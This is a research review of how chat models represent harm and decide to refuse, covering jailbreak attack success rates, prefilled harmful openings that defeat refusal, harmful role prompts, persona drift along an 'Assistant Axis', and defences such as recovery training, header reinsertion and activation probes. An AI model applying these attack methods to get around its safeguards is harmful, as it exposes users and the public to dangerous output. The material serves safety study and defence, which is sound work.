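The threshold is $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the repair for three attacks: a fixed, hand-written prompt (AIM), a method that adds automatically generated text to the request (AmpleGCG), and a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request (PAIR).

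| Model | Attack | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These are large improvements, but the comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the repair would make a model refuse harmless requests. The attackers also weren't trying to get around the repair. Leong and colleagues call the repair a proof of concept and note that the model keeps whatever shortcut it has learned.

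The repair also shows that a direction measured in the header can be used to detect harmful text in the reply, so the model must represent harm similarly in both places. After a successful attack, the model still has usable information about harm but doesn't act on it.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Another weakness of the compliance score is that it compares harmful requests, which a model normally refuses, with harmless ones, which it normally answers. The score therefore doesn't show whether an activation represents the judgment that a request is harmful or the decision to refuse it.

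Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where chat models answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they recorded activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the header. They then checked whether the activations for each mistake were more like those for a typical refused harmful request or a typical answered harmless one.

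| Type of mistake | At the last request token, it resembles | At the last header token, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the tokens after the request were missing, so they compared the activations at the end of the request with those at the end of the header. The activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. They conclude that the model mainly represents harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the header.

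They also raise an objection to this interpretation. The model might judge harmfulness at both positions but get it wrong at the header, which would group its mistakes in the same way. To rule this out, they ran a steering experiment, in which they added a direction to the model's activations and observed how the output changed.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

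The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges the request. The second is harder to interpret. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work in a shallow way, by making words of refusal more likely. If so, it would push the model towards "No" however it judged the cake, so an unchanged answer can't show that its judgment was unchanged.

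Zhao and colleagues' slides also include the opposite case. When the request was about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly" by default and "No" after they added the refusal direction. If that direction meant "this is harmful", adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The refusal direction therefore isn't simply a harmfulness direction, although the test can't establish that the model's judgment stays the same.

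### How secure is the evidence about the request's last token?

The grouping at the end of the request may have another explanation. Harmful and harmless requests often come from different collections, which may punctuate their sentences differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last request token in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, a request's position along the direction depended mainly on which token the request ended with. So two requests might look alike because both end in a question mark.

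If Zhao and colleagues' requests had this problem, a harmful request that the model answered would still resemble other harmful requests for reasons unrelated to harm. But punctuation can't easily explain why their harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake. The later study also found that, after correcting for the final token, models trained the same way still ranked requests similarly along the direction. The direction evidently reflects more than punctuation, but the neat division between the two tokens needs testing with requests that all end the same way.

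A model can apparently comply with a request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request by whether its activation looks more like those of harmful or harmless requests. On harmful requests that had gotten Qwen2 to comply, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The signal also stayed largely the same after further training a model to accept harmful requests.

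That doesn't happen with every attack. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to link the two directions more closely, found that CodeAttack suppresses both at the end of the prompt, and that the harmfulness direction became active only during the reply. In such cases the failure begins before the header, because the model hasn't yet recognized the harm.

### Signals that appear before the header

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used patching in the opposite direction. They took pairs of requests that differed in one important word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one and counted how often the model then refused the harmless request.

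Copying the activation at the harmful word worked even in the early layers, as expected, since this amounts to changing the word. In the middle layers, copying the activation at the token right after the harmful word was also very effective. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying from the token after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of the 160 pairs at best, compared with about 30% for the last token.

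Hu and colleagues argue that the model builds its refusal in the middle of the text and that the last token contains only a weakened version. This need not contradict Leong and colleagues, who studied the same Llama model, because the two experiments test different things. When Hu and colleagues change an activation early in the text, the change can affect every later token, including those in the header. Their result therefore shows that an early signal is enough to cause a refusal, but not that the signal can bypass the header. They acknowledge that the experiment tests what is sufficient, not what is necessary.

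The number of tokens replaced also matters. When they copied six neighboring tokens, copying from the end of the prompt worked slightly better than copying from the middle. They attribute this to overlap, because in a short request the last six tokens can include the one after the harmful word. But the header is five tokens long in both models they compared, so a six-token window at the end would also cover the whole header. The header as a whole may have a stronger effect than the best request token, even if a single header token has a weaker one.

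In the bomb example, the token after the harmful word is the question mark, which is also the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness encoded. The studies can therefore fit into one account, in which the model recognizes the harm near the end of the request, passes that information through the header, and chooses its first word at the header's last token.

Attacks that add text after a request fit this account too. Because a token can't attend to later tokens, the added text can't change activations at the tokens before it, though it can change those at the header tokens. Hu and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of the whole prompt and tested it on GCG, an attack of this kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 85.4% of the attacks, while a simpler detector that used only a direction at the last token caught 0.38%.

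Some of that gap comes from the weakness of the simpler detector, which caught only 13% of plainly worded harmful requests. Also, the better detector may respond to dangerous subjects rather than to any intention to refuse. But the comparison shows that information about harm can remain in the request when the last token no longer reveals it.

### Template tokens in reasoning models

Many newer models write private reasoning before they answer, and their templates mark where it begins and ends. These models don't have to decide whether to refuse at the assistant header. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) had models regenerate their reasoning from different points and found that the reasoning influenced whether they refused. For some prompts, one line of reasoning led to a refusal and another to a harmful answer. The study focused on those prompts because their outcomes varied widely,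 so they don't show how often this happens.

The template tokens that end the reasoning come just before the answer, where older models have the assistant header. They can weaken refusal as well as support it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In several models with weak safety training, the estimate was high throughout the reasoning but dropped sharply at these template tokens, and the models then answered the harmful request. Better-behaved models, such as Qwen3-Thinking and Phi, showed little or no drop.

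Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that reduced the refusal signal at the closing tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The same tokens caused no such drop for harmless requests, so the heads must have been responding to something earlier in the text.

The high estimates during the reasoning are less certain because Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on activations from the final token of each example, then applied it to tokens in the middle of the reasoning, where the same pattern may not mean the same thing. Disabling the heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the models wrote.

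Even an empty part of the template can matter for refusal. Some models have a non-reasoning mode, in which the template includes the opening and closing reasoning tags with nothing between them. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified attention heads that attended strongly to this gap when the request was harmful. Disabling them lowered a measure of refusal more than disabling randomly chosen heads did. The gap contains no words, so it can't contribute knowledge of what is harmful, and the model must be using it to hold information from elsewhere.

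### Is the header necessary or just convenient?

In ordinary post-training, every example has the header directly before the reply. If the network can store a useful summary there, nothing in training discourages this. The model would then come to rely on the header, even if it could have learned to refuse equally well without one. Patching shows that the model relies on the header, but not whether it could have learned to refuse another way.

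Budathoki and colleagues sent the request with no template at all. This removes the header but also makes the input unfamiliar to the model, so a change in refusals can't show on its own that the header is necessary.

The header tokens may well have a special learned role, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model also gathers evidence of harm at these tokens when someone inserts them partway through a reply. They could help the model refuse without being necessary for refusal.

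A direct test would keep the header in the prompt but prevent all of its tokens except the last from attending to the request. The last token could still attend to everything. If the model refused as often as before, it could refuse without passing information about the request through the other header tokens. If refusals fell while answers to ordinary questions stayed accurate, this model would depend on those tokens to refuse.

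Even a clear drop wouldn't show that a model has to work this way. Testing that would require training two copies of the same base model on the same requests and refusals. One copy would always get the standard header, while the other would get headers that vary in wording and length, and sometimes no header. Both would then go through the same patching experiments and refusal tests, including some in formats that neither was trained on.

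| Result for the copy trained with varied headers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| It refuses as reliably as the other copy, and replacing header values has less effect | The header was a convenient place to store the information |
| It refuses reliably only when a few tokens, of any kind, separate the request from the reply | The model needs room for further processing, but not these particular tokens |
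| It refuses less reliably even after more training | A fixed header helps a model of this size learn to refuse |

The second result would also explain why an empty pair of reasoning tags can matter. Template tokens give the network more places to combine information before it replies, even if their text is meaningless.

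## Do the template tokens create the Assistant, or call up a character the model already knew?

A header can be a useful place to store information about a request even if it doesn't create the Assistant. Post-training might create a largely new character and tie it to the template. Or the network might already have learned to write helpful, well-informed characters in pretraining, and post-training might mainly make the template a reliable cue for one of them.

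The two accounts predict different results when a test separates the chat model from its template.

| Test | If post-training creates the Assistant and ties it to the template | If the template calls up an existing character |
|---|---|---|
| A base model continues a plain-text dialogue with an AI assistant | It copies the layout but lacks most of the Assistant's traits | It writes a recognizable assistant |
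| A chat model continues the same dialogue without its template | The Assistant mostly disappears | The Assistant remains, because the text makes clear who is speaking |
| Researchers compare the two networks' internals | The chat model has many features that the base model lacks | The networks share most features but use them in different circumstances |

Post-training could also create the Assistant throughout the network instead of only in how the model responds to the template. The chat model would then pass the second test whether post-training created the Assistant or the base model already contained it, so only a comparison with the base model could distinguish the two accounts.

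The behavioral results partly fit each column. Base models can refuse harmful requests in plain text, and those in Maczan's experiment sometimes said that they were just AIs. His instruct models said this more often even without the template, and most often with it. Recent pretraining text also includes many chatbot conversations posted online, so a base model may have learned this particular character in addition to helpful people in general.

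### One dictionary for two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the internals of Gemma 2 2B with those of its chat version. Their tool, a crosscoder, is a small network that learns to describe the activations of both models with a single dictionary of features. A feature might stand for a request for a summary, for example. At any token, each feature $j$ has one strength $f_j$ but two directions, one for each model:

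$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The left-hand sides are the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two activations, and each $b$ is a constant. Only about 100 features are active at a typical token, which tends to make the learned features easier for people to interpret. A feature's two directions are both long if it helps to describe both models, but its base direction shrinks towards zero if it helps only with the chat model. Minder and colleagues' threshold for a "chat-only" feature is equivalent to a base direction at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

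Only 134 of the 73,728 features (about 0.2%) were chat-only. Another 62,373 (85%) had directions of similar length in both models, and most of the rest were somewhere in between. The same method found 97 chat-only features in Llama 3.1 8B and 17 in Llama 3.2 1B, although for those models the researchers replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones.

These counts depend heavily on the method. An earlier kind of crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma, but 67% of them also described the base model's activations fairly well. That method penalized long directions, so it could shrink a useful base-model direction to zero or split one shared concept into two features.

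The newer method has the opposite bias, because it can favor a feature that helps a little with both models over one that helps a lot with only one. When the researchers removed this bias, they found more chat-only features, but many of the additional ones were false. The crosscoder's errors still contained a lot of information about how the chat model behaves. It is therefore uncertain exactly how many new features there are and how much of the chat model's behavior they explain.

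Many of the 134 features concern things an assistant has to detect. Some respond to false claims, missing information, jokes or the length of reply the user wants. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and emotions, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. When Minder and colleagues amplified a feature for harmful instructions while Gemma processed a question about making cheese, its reply began with a statement that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home. Amplifying a feature for stereotypes produced a warning about stereotypes. Both replies still went on to discuss cheesemaking.

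A chat-only feature may still represent a concept the base model already had, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an existing one that now responds to different text. The earlier crosscoder provides some evidence of reuse, because it contained 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the base and chat models represented a concept in the same way but used it for different text.

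### Restoring the activations at the template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there. A feature that marks a refusal the model has just given had 97% of its activity on these tokens. These results fit the evidence that the model gathers information about a request at the header, and suggest that it does so for much more than refusal.

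To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues combined the two networks. They took the base model's activations from the middle of the network and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation. They then restored the chat model's own activations, but only at the template tokens, and checked how closely the predictions matched those of the unaltered chat model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

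$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two versions give to token $i$. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. The test used 512 conversations with replies that the chat model had written.

| Activations restored from the chat model | KL divergence, whole response | KL divergence, first nine tokens counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 1.69 |
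| Template tokens only | 0.239 | 0.507 |

Restoring the template tokens removed about half of the difference over the whole response and 70% of it over the response's second to tenth tokens. The researchers left out the first token because the last header token predicts it directly, so restoring that header token would have made the match there almost perfect.

Restoring activations at so few positions had a large effect, which matched or slightly exceeded that of restoring the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features at every token. But this doesn't show that the template creates the Assistant, because the restored activations contain any information the chat model had already computed about the user's message, and the upper half of the network came from the chat model throughout.

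The base model's unfamiliarity with the markers may also exaggerate the effect. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base version of the larger Gemma 2 9B rarely responded sensibly in Gemma's own template. If the 2B model has the same difficulty, its activations at the markers may be the least usable in the string, and replacing them would help a great deal regardless of what the chat model stores there. Useful controls would be to restore the same number of ordinary tokens and to repeat the test with plain-word labels that both models understand.

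### An axis that exists before post-training

The best evidence that the Assistant is a character the model already knew comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a swarm, and answered the same 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. The researchers averaged each model's activations over its replies to get one point per role, then did the same for its normal replies as the Assistant.

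The main way in which the roles differed was similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The Assistant was close to the first end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar{h}_r,$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation for normal replies, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the set of roles that the model fully adopted.

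To look for the same structure before post-training, researchers ran the chat model's role-playing replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main directions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters, but not that it would write as the helpful one, because it was only given text that the chat model had written.

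In a steering experiment, researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed self-descriptions, such as "My job is to", that didn't mention an AI. When steered towards the Assistant, they wrote as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals more often, and far less often as people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

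If post-training had created the direction from nothing, it should not have had such a consistent meaning in a base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. However, the test used self-descriptions rather than a dialogue between a person and an assistant. It shows that the base models had material from which the Assistant could be built, but not how much of the character would appear in an ordinary dialogue without steering.

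### Changing the character without changing the template

The axis affects which character the chat models play. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, for which the models would normally keep their AI identity. Steering away from the Assistant made them adopt the roles more fully. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented nonhuman ones. With very strong steering, both switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

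Steering towards the Assistant considerably reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a harmful role to get them. The steered models usually gave a harmless answer to a related question instead of refusing. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, even though the chat template was in place. The same kinds of questions without a role got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

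Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant's usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

| Messages that kept the model near the Assistant | Messages that moved it away |
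|---|---|
| Requests for a clearly defined task | Pressure to reflect on its own processes |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The latest message therefore seems to matter more than the previous reply's position, although each message also depended on the earlier conversation.

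This drift can affect safety. In a separate test, the researchers had a model answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance doesn't fully explain the harmful replies, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

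The researchers could reduce the problem by keeping activations within the Assistant's normal range:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If the activation $h$ is already above $\tau$, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to the role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

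The template stayed the same throughout these conversations, so it can't be enough to keep a model in character. The header therefore probably doesn't work as a simple switch that turns the Assistant on whenever it appears. But Lu and colleagues never removed the template, and a model might move even further from the Assistant without it.

### What happens while the model reads the user's turn

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific components of the Assistant in the chat model Gemma 3 4B. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features much as a crosscoder does, but for one model at a time. The model answered emotional messages as itself or in character as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and also wrote stories with characters of its own. The researchers recorded features at the five template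 tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I".

After filtering, 15 features remained that brought out some part of the Assistant when amplified. Four of these, all in an early layer, brought out the Assistant itself. For example, the model might describe how it would play the dog instead of playing it. Three of the four worked even after the character had spoken.

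The four features called up the Assistant only if the researchers amplified them during at least part of a later user turn. Danilov and colleagues suggest that the model links the Assistant to its processing of the task while it reads the user's message. The choice of speaker may therefore begin before the assistant header, just as information about harm can appear in the request before it reaches the header. The amplification was strong, though, and the features weren't mainly active when the model was acting as the Assistant. One was active mostly at the start of story requests. The experiment shows that the features can call up the Assistant, but not that they do so in an ordinary conversation.

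Other features corresponded to the Assistant's traits, and many of these still fired when the model role-played other characters. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four characters. A feature for being Google's language model fired in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the character. In stories, nearly all of these trait and identity features fired in at most 2.2% of samples.

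The stories and the role-play used the same template, and the model wrote both in the assistant's turn. But these features did not fire before the stories, which suggests that the header doesn't always activate the Assistant's traits and that the request also affects which traits the model activates. Part of the difference may come from features that fire mainly on the word "you", since the story requests didn't address a speaker as "you".

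The filtering also limits this conclusion. The researchers discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, to remove those with no connection to a particular speaker. This would also have removed any feature that the template always switches on. The study can therefore show that some of the Assistant's traits depend on the content of the request, but it can't rule out a constant contribution from the template.

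Danilov and colleagues also identified two features that help distinguish a detached Assistant from a model immersed in a role or story, a state they call "Immersive Simulation Mode". One of the features fired in only 4.3% of the Assistant samples overall, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress, the kind of message with the highest rate. In such cases the Assistant sometimes became theatrical or added stage directions. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Emotional disclosures also moved Lu and colleagues' models away from the Assistant, so the two studies may have found different signs of the same change.

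### What the user header calls up

Given only the header that opens a user's turn, chat models write typical user instructions, as Magpie showed in 2024. Some of these instructions are close copies of post-training examples. Barbero and colleagues suspect this happens because chat templates appear only during post-training, so the model associates them with the text it learned there.

To test how much of that material they could recover, they collected about 930,000 examples this way, filtered them, and trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on them. They trained a second copy on the original post-training examples. The model trained on the recovered data scored higher on school mathematics (78% compared with 74%), almost the same on general knowledge (61% for both), and much lower on following detailed instructions (50% compared with 66%).

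Prompting a model with its chat template can therefore draw out enough post-training material to teach a base model many of the same skills. This is hard to explain if the markers only select a helpful character from old books and websites. But the header isn't solely responsible, because the generated text was already quite similar to post-training examples when the prompt contained only OLMo's document-boundary token, which is also the first token of its chat template. Barbero and colleagues didn't report the same measurement for the base model.

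It is also difficult in this experiment to separate what the model learned in post-training from what it had already learned. The model was much more likely to reproduce a post-training example if similar examples had appeared earlier in its training. Some of the text it produces when given the template is therefore earlier material that post-training repeated and made it more likely to produce.

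### How both accounts can be partly right

The two accounts are compatible if we separate the token from the character it calls up. A reserved token has almost no meaning before post-training, so its connection to the Assistant must be learned then. But much of the Assistant's character may predate post-training, as the axis in base models suggests. The persona selection theory of Marks and colleagues allows for both, since it treats post-training as choosing and refining a character that the network could already write.

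How much of the character is new and how much the model already knew probably differs between traits. Friendliness and professional competence are common in human writing, so post-training may need to do little more than select them. Knowing which company made the model, or which requests its developer wants it to decline, requires more specific training. Some of Gemma's chat-only features fit this description, but a feature can be new without depending on the template.

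In Maczan's experiment on disclaimers, adding the disclaimer direction to Llama 3.1 8B in plain text brought its disclaimers up to about the rate in the template. The network seems to have kept what it needed to produce disclaimers, even though the markers that normally cue them were missing. If refusal worked the same way, a clear plain-text description of the speaker might restore much of it, but refusal would be harder to restore if it depended on processing at the header itself.

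A more direct test would give the base and chat models the same ordinary dialogue between a person and an AI assistant, once as plain text and once in the chat template. As each model continued the dialogue, researchers would measure its position on the Assistant Axis and the activity of the chat-only features. If the base model's results in plain text were close to the chat model's, the template would mainly be a cue for a character the base model had already learned. If only the chat model came close to its usual position without the template, post-training would have created something that no longer depended on the markers.

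## Does refusal depend on where the model is in its own reply?

The assistant header in a chat template marks where a reply begins as well as who is speaking, and the refusals a model is trained to give almost always start there. A model could therefore learn to refuse at the start of its turn without learning to stop partway through a harmful answer.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that post-training makes a model safe mainly by changing the first few tokens of its replies. They call this problem shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

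Starting the reply with a few words of refusal can make even a base model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal seldom go on to do what they refused, so post-training may only have to make the model open with one.

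Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. They then used KL divergence to measure how much chat models and their base models differed in their predictions at each token of these answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones, where the chat models predicted the next token much like the base models did.

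Post-training also changes how ordinary replies begin, so some of the early difference may be unrelated to safety. The small difference later in the reply is more informative, because a model that had learned to abandon harmful answers should have differed more from its base model there.

The reason this matters is clear from splitting the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into two factors:

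$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_2, \dots, h_n \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and, once it has started, a 90% chance of finishing it, which makes 45% overall. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, the overall chance falls to 0.09%. If a prefill then supplies the first token of the answer, the model has already started, and the chance of a harmful answer rises to 90%.

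Ordinary post-training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always refuses immediately will rarely write the harmful openings that training could penalize.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second factor by training the model on 256 recovery examples, each of which combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal came at the start of the reply. Otherwise, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behavior the same. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-7B-Chat when its reply already began with part of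 a harmful answer.

| Tokens of the harmful answer already in place | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the original model's loss of caution came within the first five tokens, as the theory predicts. But even after 40 tokens, 43% of its continuations weren't harmful. Recovery training also cut the success rate of an attack that adds text to the request from 36.5% to 18.4%, with little loss of quality in ordinary replies.

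The recovery examples have no assistant header between the harmful text and the refusal. A model can therefore learn to refuse without a header directly before it, which suggests that the header is a convenient place to decide whether to refuse, but not a necessary one. But the header still appears earlier in the string, so the model may still use information it stored there.

### Inserting the header again

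*Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer harmful openings. The researchers trained a GPT model to answer harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They placed the beginning of such an answer in another model's turn, let that model write 50 more tokens and searched those tokens for typical refusal phrases.

With only 25 harmful tokens already in the reply, refusal rates on the AdvBench benchmark fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in the open models. The researchers then tried several ways to restore refusal. In one, they inserted the assistant header again after the harmful text and let the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refused, the software stopped the reply. Otherwise, the software discarded the extra tokens and continued the original answer.

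The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, on four sets of requests.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Inserting the header again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Asking the model to judge its own reply | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
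| Classifier that reads the header's activations | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The researchers present the recovery training result as a failure to generalize. It could also be seen as a partial success, since this training places refusals within the first hundred tokens and the model still refused about half of the requests after 500 tokens.

Inserting the header worked better and required no training. The model also didn't refuse every time it saw a second header. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, inserting the header wrongly flagged 6.2% of replies, compared with 20.6% when the model judged its own replies. On seven benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, inserting the header flagged at most 0.6% of replies.

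The researchers reported a similar recovery in Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell below 25% after 100 harmful tokens, but inserting a substitute for the header raised it to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. With the substitute, the rate was at least 90% across all four sets of requests and openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

The Claude test is less exact because customers can't write Claude's template tokens. The researchers instead added another assistant message containing only the word "assistant". Outsiders can't see how Anthropic's software joins two assistant messages in a row. If it merged them, Claude would have received a stray word after the harmful text and no new header. The result shows that a small interruption can restore refusal in a commercial model, but it doesn't show which part of the interruption did so.

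### Reading harm from the header's activations

The classifier in the last row of the table is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation and converts it into a probability. To train it, the researchers collected harmful and harmless replies, inserted a header every 25 tokens and recorded the activation at one token of each header. For comparison, they trained another probe on the activation at the last token the model wrote before each header.

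The header probe classified more than 99.5% of new examples correctly across several model families. The probe on the last written token was considerably less accurate in every family. As replies got longer in Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the header and harder to tell apart at the last written token.

This makes sense because predicting the next word in the middle of a sentence may depend more on grammar than on the purpose of the reply. At a header, the model has to begin a new reply, so information about the whole conversation becomes useful. But the model can only get that information from earlier tokens, so a poor result at the last written token doesn't mean the information was missing from the rest of the text.

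The probe's accuracy may also be partly due to the data. All the harmful training text came from the same GPT model, while the harmless text came from other collections, so the probe could have learned to recognize that model's style. The tests with long harmful openings can't rule this out because they used text from the same GPT model. Attacks on the request provide better evidence because each tested model wrote the harmful reply itself. In those tests, the probe reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on Gemma-2-9B from 76.5% to 2%.

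The researchers trained the probe to recognize harm, and their software stopped the reply, so the probe's detection rate doesn't measure the model's own tendency to refuse. In a small DeepSeek reasoning model, inserting the header restored refusal less well, but the probe still detected nearly everything harmful. The model evidently had information about harm at the header that it didn't always use to refuse.

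### Is the safety training concentrated in the header?

The researchers conclude that alignment is concentrated in the header tokens, which they call "Safety Tokens". In an experiment on Gemma that seems to support this, they tracked several internal features associated with refusal while the model processed a harmful answer. The features were almost inactive throughout the answer but became strongly active at the inserted header, especially at the word "model" and the line break after it. This was a single example, but it matches what happened to the model's replies.

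However, asking Gemma to judge its own reply worked slightly better than inserting the header. If the knowledge that a reply is harmful were available only through the header, the question shouldn't have worked so well. The comparison is imperfect, because a question normally comes in a new user turn, so the model's answer would also follow an assistant header. But unlike a bare header, the question also gives the model an explicit reason to think about harm.

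The two methods differed much more in other models. The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over four attacks on AdvBench requests, with a check every 25 tokens.

| Model | No check | Header inserted | Model judges its own reply | Probe on the header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
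| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 62.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 2.0% |

Self-judgment worked better than the header in four of the five models but much worse in Qwen2.5-7B. In Ministral-8B, the attacks still succeeded 60% of the time after the header was back in place. A header can't restore a refusal habit that was weak to begin with, and the researchers observe that restoring the header works best in models that already refuse reliably.

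A simpler explanation is that post-training taught the model to decide whether to refuse at the start of a turn, and the inserted header makes it decide again, now with a harmful answer in its context. If so, another clear signal of a fresh start might work as well as the header.

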